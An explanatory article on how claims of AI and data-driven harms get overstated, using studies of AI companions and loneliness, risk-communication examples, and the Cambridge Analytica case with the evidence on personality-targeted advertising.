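# Overstated AI harms and the credibility of later warnings

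## What does it mean to say an AI harm was overstated?

A claim about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is overstated if it presents the harm as more certain, larger, more frequent or more immediate than the evidence available at the time supported. This is different from being wrong, because an overstated claim can still come true by luck and a careful one can turn out false. Researchers, journalists, campaigners and AI companies have warned of many harms, from manipulated elections to mass loneliness. Some of these warnings held up, but others proved weaker than claimed when somebody tested them. The best known of these is the claim that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica swung elections with advertisements matched to voters' personalities.

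### The parts of a claim

The headline "AI companions are making a generation lonely" is invented, but of a familiar kind. It makes five claims: young people use chatbots as companions, this use makes them lonelier, the effect is large enough to call them lonely, it is common enough to describe a generation, and it is already happening. Any one of these claims can be false while the other four are true.

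There is good evidence that many young people use AI as a companion. The polling firm Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had done so, as the journalist Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). That is a large minority, but far from a whole generation. Those who used AI as a friend were also lonelier, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. The survey is an observational study, meaning that people were not randomly assigned to use AI as a friend, so other differences between those who did and those who didn't may explain the result.

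A randomised experiment avoids that difficulty by assigning people to groups at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and for a single day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A drop of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to about 46th place in 100, counting from the least lonely. Emotional state and wider wellbeing did not change significantly. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, but only 442 people answered that survey, and the two-week group reported using AI less than the other group.

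There is decent evidence that two weeks without AI assistants makes regular users slightly less lonely. The headline goes well beyond that evidence, though nobody has refuted it. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the experiment is barely relevant to AI companions, and two weeks is too short to show what happens to a generation over years.

### Five ways a warning can turn out

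Suppose a nurses' union warns that a new AI triage program, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, will within a year delay treatment for stroke patients by half an hour. A year later no such delay is on record. People may then say that the harm "never happened", but that phrase covers at least five different outcomes:

- Refuted. Sixty hospitals draw lots for the program, and stroke patients wait equally long, to within a minute, with it and without it.
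- Real but smaller. The trial finds a delay of four minutes.
- Never tested. No hospital kept waiting times from before the program arrived, so there is nothing to compare.
- Premature. Staff ignore the rankings in the first year. Three years on they rely on a newer version, and the delay appears.
- Prevented because people acted. Managers read the warning and have a nurse check every ranking, and waiting times stay as they were.

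Four minutes may still matter to a stroke patient, so calling the warning "debunked" because of that result would be an overstatement in the other direction. The last three outcomes are harder to tell apart because in each case no harm has been recorded by the end of the first year. Distinguishing them requires knowing whether anyone measured the harm, whether staff had begun to use the program in the way the union assumed, and what happened in hospitals that ignored the warning.

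Two of the labels are also easy to abuse, so using either as a defence requires its own evidence. A warning that names no date can be called "premature" for ever. A warning that people heed can look mistaken afterwards, which is known as the preparedness paradox (some people loosely call it the prevention paradox, but that term has another meaning in epidemiology). Anyone whose forecast fails can therefore claim that it led people to prevent the harm.

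### Reading the numbers

Many overstated claims about harm contain only accurate figures. Suppose that 6 in 100,000 people suffer some harm each year, and that the rate among users of a certain product is 9 in 100,000. The relative increase is 50%, and the absolute increase is 3 cases per 100,000. If the starting rate were 20,000 in 100,000, the same 50% increase would mean 10,000 extra cases per 100,000. A small absolute increase can still matter, since 3 in 100,000 comes to 3,000 extra cases a year among 100 million users. A headline that gives only the relative increase leaves out the starting rate and the number of people exposed, which readers need to judge the size of the harm.

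In 1995, British press reports and letters to doctors said that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute rise was about 14 women in 100,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the medical review *Words or numbers?* attributes many unwanted pregnancies and abortions to the scare.

Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested the two formats on a live BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers read that mushroom eaters had a 50% lower risk, and others that their risk was 9 in 100 instead of 19 in 100. When readers who saw only the 50% figure guessed the underlying risks, their median answers were close, at 9 and 17 in 100, but individual guesses varied widely. Their median error on the higher risk was 11 points, against zero for readers of the absolute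 version, who only had to remember the number. The absolute version was no less interesting or easy to read. The format also affects doctors' judgments. In an earlier study that Farmer and colleagues cite, 94% of doctors called a drug effective when they saw its benefit in relative terms, and 68% when they saw the same benefit as two percentage points.

An average can also hide a possible harm to a minority of users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that behaved either warmly, as if seeking a relationship, or coldly. The trial found no detectable average effect on social or emotional health. But 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it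 less, which the researchers interpreted as an early signal of dependency, though this was based on survey answers and is not a diagnosis. They estimated one additional such person for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. "No effect on the average user" and "a worrying sign in a minority" are both fair descriptions of this trial, but either would mislead alone.

The opposite mistake is to apply a result from one group to everyone. In 2002 the leaders of a large American trial of hormone therapy announced that the therapy's harms outweighed its benefits for women after the menopause. According to *Are you understanding what I am saying?*, an article on communication in epidemiology, the trial had recruited heavily among women aged 60 and over and included relatively few healthier women in their fifties, which the announcement did not mention.

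Every estimate also has a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Zhao and colleagues' result for loneliness implies an interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the published figure.

Randomised experiments can also report correlations. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different voices and topics for a month of conversations with ChatGPT. Those who spent more time talking ended the month lonelier, even after adjustment for how lonely they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, so the link between heavy use and loneliness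 is a correlation, like Gallup's. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include such a group. They assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games, and found no significant overall effect on social health. The trial offers no evidence of overall harm, but it was too small to show that companion chatbots are harmless. With about ninety people in each group, a plain comparison has a confidence interval that extends about 0.3 standard deviations either way, though repeated measurements can narrow it. The trial would probably miss an effect of the size that Zhao and colleagues found.

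*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that the usual significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* reports that around half of published papers across several fields nonetheless conclude "no effect" from a non-significant result. One remedy is an equivalence test, in which the researcher first names the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the data exclude anything that large. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the difference in social health between warm and cold chatbots was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This is evidence that there is no meaningful difference if only effects above 0.2 matter, but not if an effect of 0.05 does. Either way, the result does not cover the difference between having a chatbot and having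 none.

For rare disasters, *Missing data as data* uses the "rule of three", an approximation that applies to large samples. If an event has not occurred in *n* reports, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from zero to 3/*n*. Finding no psychiatric crises among 3,000 monitored users is therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be 100,000 people in a service with 100 million users.

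### What was known at the time

A false alarm is a warning about an event that does not happen, and a miss is a harmful event that came without a warning. Warning on weaker evidence reduces misses but increases false alarms. A false alarm is not necessarily an overstatement. Someone who gives each of ten harms a 20% chance should expect about eight of them not to happen, so those eight would not show that the forecast was overstated. Calling all ten inevitable would have been an overstatement even if two of them happened.

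People find it hard to judge a decision only by what was known when it was made. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked twenty students to rate, from −3 to 3, a doctor's decision to perform a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the doctor knew the same things in both versions. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger gap. The gap appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

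Information the doctor could not have had is irrelevant to how well the doctor decided, and the same is true of a warning. A warning should be judged by the evidence the warner had or could easily have got, and by whether that evidence justified how firmly the warner spoke. Baron and Hershey still give outcomes some weight. If a judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of it, and results over a series of similar decisions are some evidence of the odds. One failed warning should therefore count for little if the forecaster published the reasoning, while a string of failures should count for more if the forecaster never gave any.

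### Mistaken or dishonest

When people learn that a claim was overstated, they have to decide what this reveals about the person who made it. Their judgment affects that person's credibility, meaning how far people will believe the next claim because of who makes it. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, had readers rate the author of a science blog on pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three groups: expertise, integrity (which includes honesty) and benevolence. The three overlap, but a reader can trust an expert's honesty while doubting their expertise, or the reverse.

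The difference matters because people judge failures of competence and honesty differently. Drawing on earlier research, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues argue in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004) that people tend to discount a single poor performance, since competent people have bad days. But they take a single dishonest act as a reliable sign of character, because they assume honest people don't commit one. In their two experiments, an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, while a denial worked better after an accusation about integrity.

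It is often hard to say whether an overstated warning is a mistake or dishonest. A campaigner who says "50% more" but leaves out the absolute figure, 6 in 100,000, has made no factual error. But *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* discusses this practice, using the example of breast screening that "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%", which means it saves one woman in 1,000. A reader who later finds the absolute figure may well conclude that the speaker knew it all along.

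## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and what was claimed for it?

Cambridge Analytica worked for Ted Cruz and then for Donald Trump in the 2016 American presidential race. It paid for the Facebook data of tens of millions of people, nearly all of whom had never agreed to share it, and used it to estimate their personalities. The firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, told clients that these estimates made political advertising more persuasive, and many of the firm's fiercest critics believed him. The evidence for the data harvest is strong, but nobody has shown that the personality profiles decided an election.

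### From a quiz to a voter file

The most detailed official account is *Opinion of the Commission*, which Phillips wrote for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2019. The FTC had charged the firm with deceiving consumers, and the firm, by then bankrupt, did not contest the facts in the opinion. Those facts largely match what Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found on the firm's computers. The ICO closed its investigation with a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

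In late 2013 or early 2014 the firm learned of research at the University of Cambridge that predicted personality from the public pages people "liked" on Facebook. The predictions covered five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university, agreed to build a commercial version. He already had an app registered with Facebook, which at the time let apps collect data from their users and their users' friends. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop apps collecting friends' data, but gave existing apps another year.

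In June 2014 Kogan's new company signed a contract with SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's British sister company. (Nix ran both, and they traded as one business.) The work cost the firm more than $500,000 and went as follows:

1. A survey company recruited Americans in four waves and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions about themselves and their politics.
2. The app asked for access to their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first, so Kogan and the firm added a promise: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". In fact the app took each user's Facebook ID, which leads straight to a profile.
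3. The app also took the names, birthdates, locations and likes of the users' friends. About 250,000 to 270,000 people used it in the United States, and through them it reached 50 to 65 million friends.
4. Kogan trained an algorithm on the people who had answered the survey, then used it to estimate the personalities of their friends from likes alone. He generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting a score.
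5. He matched these people to voter records by name, date of birth and location, and sent the firm their scores for personality, likely party and voting habits.
6. The firm merged the scores with voter and consumer data it had bought, built further models on top, and looked for clusters of similar people to target with advertisements.

Published totals differ because they count different things. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide, while the firm received data on about 30 million registered American voters.

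How campaigns used the scores is much less clear. The firm hired AggregateIQ, a Canadian company, to place advertisements for its clients in October 2014, before that year's midterm elections. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data also fed into the 2016 presidential campaign, but it could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used it. In *Dynamo Recoveries Limited v Alexander Nix*, a High Court judgment on a dispute over the firm's collapse, Moulder (2024) recorded Nix's evidence that the firm dropped Kogan's models around November 2015 because Facebook's own algorithms were better at finding an audience. After the scandal, Nix had an obvious interest in playing down the data, though he also told the court that the firm had helped win the White House.

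### The pitch, and the critics who believed it

The firm boasted in its marketing material of "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." The political scientist Eitan Hersh described a September 2016 talk by Nix to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018). According to Hersh, Nix said the firm, working for Cruz, had picked out voters who were "very low in neuroticism, quite low in openness, and slightly conscientious", narrowed them to those likely to care about gun rights, and fitted a message to that personality. Nix later said the firm had given up Kogan's models ten months before this talk.

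Christopher Wylie, the former employee who became the main whistleblower, described the same product as a weapon. Wylie (2018), in *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, told senators that Steve Bannon, then the firm's vice president, had wanted "an arsenal of informational weapons", and that the firm looked for mental and emotional vulnerabilities to exploit. Wylie answered those who doubted that profiling works by saying that scientific journals were full of evidence for it. Likes can reveal something about personality, but whether advertisements matched to personality change votes is a separate question, which experimenters have tested. Wylie was poorly placed to know what the advertisements achieved, since he left in 2014 and said he had never worked directly on the firm's American campaigns.

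Press coverage made bolder claims over time. *The Guardian* first reported in December 2015 that the Cruz campaign was using data harvested from Facebook users largely without permission, which proved correct. In March 2017 the same paper reported that the exploitation of voters' data had been "cited as a key factor in both the Brexit and Trump victories". Two months later it ran an article on the referendum headlined "The Great British Brexit Robbery: How our Democracy was hijacked". Wylie's account appeared in March 2018 in *The Observer* and *The New York Times* and on Channel 4, which also secretly filmed Nix. In February 2019 a House of Commons committee published its final report on disinformation, and its chair, Damian Collins, warned that personalised "dark adverts" were putting democracy at risk. That July, Netflix released *The Great Hack*, a documentary about the scandal.

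Criticism of Cambridge Analytica was an example of what Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, named "criti-hype" in 2021. Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its sellers' exaggerated account of its power. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term to the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Nix promoted his firm by claiming that it could find the right psychological lever for each voter. Critics objected to this, but they believed his account of how well it worked and repeated it as a reason to fear the firm.

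Insiders' boasts about the firm sounded like confessions when its critics quoted them, and the critics were right that it had behaved badly. But salesmen have good reason to exaggerate, and Hersh pointed out that journalists had believed such claims before. He cited stories from 2004, 2008 and 2012 about campaigns that could supposedly tell what individual voters thought, none of which matched what the campaigns could do. After each election people want to know why the winner won, and the latest technology is an appealing explanation.

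In *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy*, Cobbe (2020) complained that too many people had "bought Cambridge Analytica's snake oil". In her view, the firm distracted attention from Facebook, whose ordinary advertising tools already let any campaign do much the same thing. Nick Confessore, one of the *New York Times* reporters who broke the 2018 story, likewise wrote that most of the famous data points had been on sale to anyone with the money. The political blog Hot Air (2020) reproduced his posts.

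### Why Hersh doubted that it worked

Hersh, who had studied campaign databases for years, testified in May 2018 that the firm's targeting had probably been ineffective. In his talk, Nix had defined a persuadable voter as someone who was likely to vote but whose preference the campaign did not know. According to Hersh, fitting that definition is almost no indication of whether a person can be persuaded.

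The personality scores would also have contained many errors. Hersh had examined models that predict whether a voter is black or Hispanic and found that they were wrong 25–30% of the time. Personality is harder to predict than race or ethnicity, which ought to be fairly easy to infer from a name and an address. The errors matter because Hersh and a colleague had found in experiments that voters punish candidates for sending them messages meant for another group, which often cancels out the gains from well-aimed ones. Campaigns also struggle to learn from their mistakes, because the secret ballot hides whom each person voted for. Trump's victory proves little about the firm, since so much else was going on in that election.

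Hersh did think Facebook data could help a campaign in states where voters do not register with a party. The campaign could use it to identify its own supporters and get them to the polls, which is much easier than changing minds. He also said there was "a high degree of uncertainty" in his scepticism. Neither the firm nor Facebook had published an experiment on the advertisements, and independent researchers could not run their own checks without Facebook's data.

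### What the Information Commissioner found

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, sent her closing letter to a parliamentary committee on 2 October 2020. Her investigators had examined 42 computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct how Cambridge Analytica handled personal data. They did not set out to measure whether its advertising changed votes, so the letter is not evidence either way.

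Denham saw no proprietary technology in Cambridge Analytica's methods. The firm did most of its data science with free, widely used software, testing standard models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for everyone else, who made up nearly all of the people the firm hoped to reach.

Denham wrote that the claim of 5,000 data points "may have been an exaggeration". Her partial inventory of the firm's datasets in September 2015 allows a rough check:

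| Data | Items per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality inventories | 10 | 30 million |

A person who appeared in all five of these files would have had about 4,130 data points, only ten of them from the personality inventories. At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five, compared with the 230 million the firm claimed. The firm also held other datasets, so some people's totals may have been higher, but Denham found that the number of data points varied considerably from person to person.

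In internal messages, some people at the firm also doubted the accuracy of its predictions and worried that its public statements did not match its actual work. That makes it harder to treat the sales pitch as an honest mistake, at least by anyone who had heard those concerns.

Denham found no evidence to change her earlier view that the firm had not been involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some initial enquiries. These included a limited analysis of UK Independence Party (UKIP) membership data for the campaign group Leave.EU. Kogan's data could not have played a part, because the data he gave the firm covered American voters. Much of the suspicion arose because AggregateIQ had worked both for the firm in the United States and for several Leave campaigns, including Vote Leave. Denham found no evidence that those campaigns had shared personal data with one another through AggregateIQ,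 apart from an administrative error corrected the next day. Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP who had sat on the committee's inquiry, thought she had accepted the company's explanations too readily. Lucas (2020), in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, noted that Canada's privacy regulator had found inadequate consent for some of AggregateIQ's work for Vote Leave. MPs asked again about AggregateIQ's relationship with Cambridge Analytica in January 2021, at the hearing published as the DCMS Committee's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2021). Denham repeated that the two firms had not been close at the time of the referendum.

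The letter did not clear the firm. Investigators found Facebook data spread across personal Gmail accounts and servers with little thought for security, and they found plans to move data offshore, out of the regulator's reach. Denham wrote that the firm's poor data practices would probably have led to further action against it if it had stayed in business.

### How the correction went too far

Several outlets nonetheless reported that the firm had done nothing unlawful. City A.M.'s *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* reported that Denham had found it "had not acted illegally". The headline of MediaPost's *Big Dada* said the firm "Broke No Laws", although the article warned against treating it as innocent. IIC's *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) extended the supposed clearance to the American election, although Denham suspected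 that campaigners had used the Facebook data there.

Denham wrote none of this. The confusion probably comes from a paragraph in which she reported "no significant breaches" that called for formal action, but that paragraph is about campaign groups on both sides of the referendum. Even Cobbe's otherwise careful article applied the phrase to Cambridge Analytica. Other journalists reported the letter accurately. Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn’t Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says*, for example, kept to the narrower finding.

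Brendan O'Neill was right in The Spectator's *The collapse of the Cambridge Analytica conspiracy theory* (2020) that the Brexit story had failed, but he also argued that the firm had used online data in a fairly standard way. Denham had called the firm's analytical methods well recognised, but that description did not cover getting the data with a false promise, which O'Neill did not mention.

The firm's critics misread the letter too. Lucas wrote that Denham had confirmed that unlawfully obtained Facebook data was used to support Trump, when she only suspected it. He also wrote that no informed inquirer had ever alleged a connection between the firm and the Leave campaigns. But *The Guardian*, citing *The Observer*, had reported in March 2017 that a company matching Cambridge Analytica's description "played a key role" in persuading Britons to leave the EU.

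### The wrongs that authorities did establish

Open Rights Group's *Bigger than Cambridge Analytica* placed the truth somewhere between the two camps, and stressed that Facebook had broken data protection law by failing to protect its users. Regulators and courts imposed these penalties without having to decide whether personality-based advertising works:

| Who | Wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Deceiving users about their control over their data, in breach of a 2012 FTC order | $5 billion |
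| Facebook | Failing to protect users' data, under British law | £500,000 |
| Cambridge Analytica | Telling app users falsely that it would not collect identifying data, and making false claims about its part in a transatlantic privacy scheme | FTC order against the bankrupt firm |
| SCL Elections | Failing to comply with an ICO enforcement notice | £18,000 |
| Alexander Nix | Letting his companies market potentially unethical services | Seven-year ban from running companies |

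Nix and Kogan also settled with the FTC, and had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The services that led to Nix's ban included bribery stings and campaigns to discourage people from voting, according to LBC's *Ex-Cambridge Analytica boss banned from being a company director*. Nix did not dispute that his companies had offered these services, but the ban did not depend on proof that the companies had carried them out.

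## Do advertisements matched to personality persuade better?

Cambridge Analytica sold psychographic targeting, which means choosing or writing messages to fit a person's measured or predicted personality. It can win votes only if people's Facebook likes reveal their personalities, their personalities affect which message works on them, and the better message changes what they do. Researchers have good evidence for the first condition and some evidence of small effects for the second. The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from Facebook campaigns for beauty products and phone games, and critics dispute what those campaigns measured.

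### From likes to personality

Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel reported in 2013 that Facebook likes predict private traits. Two years later Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared such predictions with the judgments of people who knew the person. Predictions from likes were more accurate than the judgments of friends and relatives, and 300 likes were enough to make them more accurate than a spouse's, according to *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of research on online manipulation and how people can resist it.

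Even when personality predictions from Facebook likes are more accurate than a spouse's judgment, they can still contain plenty of error. Aleksandr Kogan, who supplied Cambridge Analytica's scores, usually accepted ten likes as enough. The usual measure of accuracy is also imperfect, because it relies on people's own answers to a questionnaire.

Errors in this first step, sorting people by personality, reduce the effect at every later step. Suppose there are two personality types, and an advertisement wins over 20% of the people it fits and 10% of the people it doesn't. If a campaign sorted everyone correctly, matched advertisements would win over 10 percentage points more people than mismatched ones. If it sorted only 70% correctly, it would win over 17% of its "matched" group and 13% of its "mismatched" group, a gain of 4 points. If one in ten of the people won over then acted on the new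 opinion, the gain would fall to 0.4 points, or 400 people in 100,000.

### The Facebook campaigns

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports on three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target by personality, so the researchers used likes as a stand-in. In a database of people who had taken a personality test and shared their likes, fans of "Stargate" and "Computers" tended to be introverted and fans of "Making People Laugh" extraverted. The researchers then asked Facebook to show their advertisements to people with at least one of the chosen likes.

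The largest campaign ran for a week and promoted a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements to suit introverts and five to suit extraverts, and both kinds went to both audiences:

| Audience | Introverted advertisements | Extraverted advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 121 purchases among 762,197 women (15.9 per 100,000) | 62 among 762,218 (8.1 per 100,000) |
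| Extraverted | 90 among 791,270 (11.4 per 100,000) | 117 among 814,308 (14.4 per 100,000) |

Altogether, the matched advertisements led to 238 purchases among 1,576,505 women, and the mismatched ones to 152 among 1,553,488. The purchase rate was 1.54 times as high with matching, which amounts to about 5 extra purchases for every 100,000 women reached. The abstract gives only the relative figure, "up to 50% more purchases". Such a small gain can still matter to a shop, because each sale cost about £8 in advertising with matching and nearly £13 with mismatching. Matching had no effect on clicks: 0.33% of the women clicked either way.

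The second campaign advertised a crossword app to Americans high or low in openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. The app was installed by 0.66% of people after a matched advertisement and 0.51% after a mismatched one. The whole difference came from people low in openness, who installed it at a rate of 0.96% after a matched advertisement and 0.41% after a mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after a mismatched advertisement, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

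The third campaign had only one audience, women aged 35 and over with a connection to similar games, who the researchers inferred were rather introverted. The company's usual text for its bubble-shooting game promised "intense action". The tailored version began "Phew! Hard day?" and suggested winding down with a puzzle. It raised the installation rate from 0.32% to 0.37%.

### Who saw which advertisement?

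Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that nobody had randomly assigned people to these advertisements. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software, which is built to find the people most likely to respond, selected who within each audience saw each advertisement. Suppose the quiet beauty advertisements got their first clicks from women in their thirties and the lively ones from women aged twenty. The software would show each kind to more women of the same age. If older women spend more on beauty products, the quiet advertisements would then appear to sell better, regardless of the viewers' personalities.

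A comparison of two advertisements mixes the effect of their content with the effect of who the algorithm shows them to, a problem Braun and Schwartz (2024) call divergent delivery. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people targeted as low in openness and the other one reached 8,926.

Measuring the effect of advertising without random assignment can produce large errors. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) used 15 randomised experiments on Facebook to test whether statistical methods could recover the results without using the randomisation. The methods overestimated the effect of advertising, and in half of the experiments every method's estimate of the effect on purchases was off by a factor of three. Matz and colleagues did not use those methods, but an error of that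 size would turn a true advantage of 18% into the 54% they found.

The study also had no group that saw no advertisement, so nobody can tell how many of the 238 buyers would have bought something anyway. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* that Facebook's owner, Meta, offers "lift" tests that include such a group, as well as tests that compare one advertisement with another.

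The marketing professor Byron Sharp and two colleagues also questioned the use of clicks as a measure and suspected that some advertisements did better because they were better made. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2018), Sharp said there was "no real proof that psychographic targeting offers anything extra" to Facebook's advertisers. The objection to clicks doesn't apply to the beauty campaign, where the only difference in results was in purchases.

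The point about quality is stronger. Showing each advertisement to both audiences, as the first two campaigns did, tests whether fit matters. But advertisers would not choose to run mismatched advertisements, so the practical alternative to matching is to show everyone the better advertisement. In the beauty campaign, 13.6 in 100,000 women shown the introverted advertisements across both audiences made a purchase, compared with 15.1 under matching. The gain of 1.5 per 100,000 depends on a difference among extraverts that could be due to chance. In the crossword campaign, showing everybody the low-openness advertisement would have done at least as well as matching. The third campaign used the company's ordinary text for comparison, but it had only one audience, so the effect of a better fit is hard to separate from that of a better slogan. Matz and colleagues offered supplementary evidence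 that general appeal did not fully explain the results.

The researchers replied to Eckles that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They also argued that their estimates were conservative, because they had inferred each person's personality from a single like. The original paper had adjusted the beauty results for age, and the effect held. But Facebook's software can use far more than age, and Facebook gave the researchers only group totals.

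That last argument also gives a reason to doubt that personality explains the result. People with the likes used to find extraverts were, on average, 0.54 standard deviations more extraverted than the mean, while those with the likes used to find introverts were only 0.20 standard deviations more introverted. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 71% of the "extraverts" were more extraverted than average, and just 58% of the "introverts" were more introverted. By the arithmetic of the two-type example, sorting this poor would shrink the measured difference to less than a third of any true effect. To produce 5 extra purchases per 100,000, correctly sorted women would have had to buy about seven times as often after a matching advertisement as after a mismatched one. This is a crude model, but a sevenfold effect is hard to believe. It seems more likely that something besides personality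 affected purchases, such as the interests that likes also reveal, or Facebook's choice of viewers.

The findings are still useful to advertisers, who may pay less per sale if they pick audiences by their likes, write for each audience and leave delivery to Facebook. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) likewise advises marketers to keep using such tests if they only want to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings. But the campaigns do not establish that personality was the reason for any saving, and none of them was political.

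Matz and colleagues mentioned a report that a 2016 presidential campaign had used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but said it was uncertain whether the report was true. Columbia Business School's publicity for the research was bolder. *Just One Click Can Reveal Your Most Basic Motivations* told readers that "psychological mass persuasion isn’t science fiction" and would only become more effective. Eight years later, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) still summarised research on psychological targeting as having found "substantial changes in behavior".

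### Political advertisements

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political messages in four online studies with British participants. Microtargeting means choosing messages for small groups or individuals using several items of personal data, but these studies used only one, the personality trait of openness. The researchers picked ten real advertisements from 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the UK. They used a language model developed in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* to score how well each text would suit open-minded people. Participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was, from 1 to 5, and filled in a questionnaire on their own openness.

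The mismatch between a person and an advertisement was the absolute difference between their openness scores, in standard deviations. In two further studies, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it.

| Advertisements | Participants | Change in rating per standard deviation of mismatch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
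| Real, first study | 440 | −0.07 points | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Real, second study | about 800 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | −0.01 | −0.02 to just above 0 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

The GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-3 had hardly followed its instructions, since the two versions differed in openness by only 0.07 standard deviations across all its rewrites, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT. Both models are old, so neither result is strong evidence of what current ones can do. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models now write more effective donation appeals than people do at various levels of personalisation, which suggests that their advantage does not come only from tailoring appeals to the reader.

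The larger effects, for the real advertisements, are harder to interpret because everyone in those two studies rated the same ten advertisements, which differed in subject as well as style. If open-minded people prefer an appeal for a wildlife charity to a notice about road tax, the subject may matter more than the wording. The rewriting studies found smaller effects, but they are the better test of whether matching works. They largely avoid this problem because each participant saw one of two versions of the same advertisement, chosen at random.

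### From a rating to a vote

Simchon and colleagues acknowledged that their effects were "rather small", but argued that small effects add up across a population. They simulated 100,000 ratings with a typical mismatch and again with a perfect match. The perfect match put 2,490 more people above 3, the midpoint of the scale. The researchers described these people as "persuaded", and pointed out that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections.

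A rough calculation shows where a number like that comes from. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) later collected ratings of the same kind for *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Those ratings averaged about 2.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.26. With that spread, roughly 2,500 people in 100,000 are within 0.08 points below the midpoint. If everyone's rating rises by 0.08 points, all of them cross the midpoint and count as "persuaded", although each has only moved from, for example, 2.96 to 3.04.

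The total depends heavily on the cut-off and the size of the effect. With the cut-off at 4 instead of 3, the same shift would persuade about 1,500 people. With the cut-off at the midpoint but ChatGPT's smaller effect of 0.03, the ads would persuade about 900. The simulation also assumes a perfect match based on a questionnaire, so a campaign that had to guess openness from likes would persuade fewer people.

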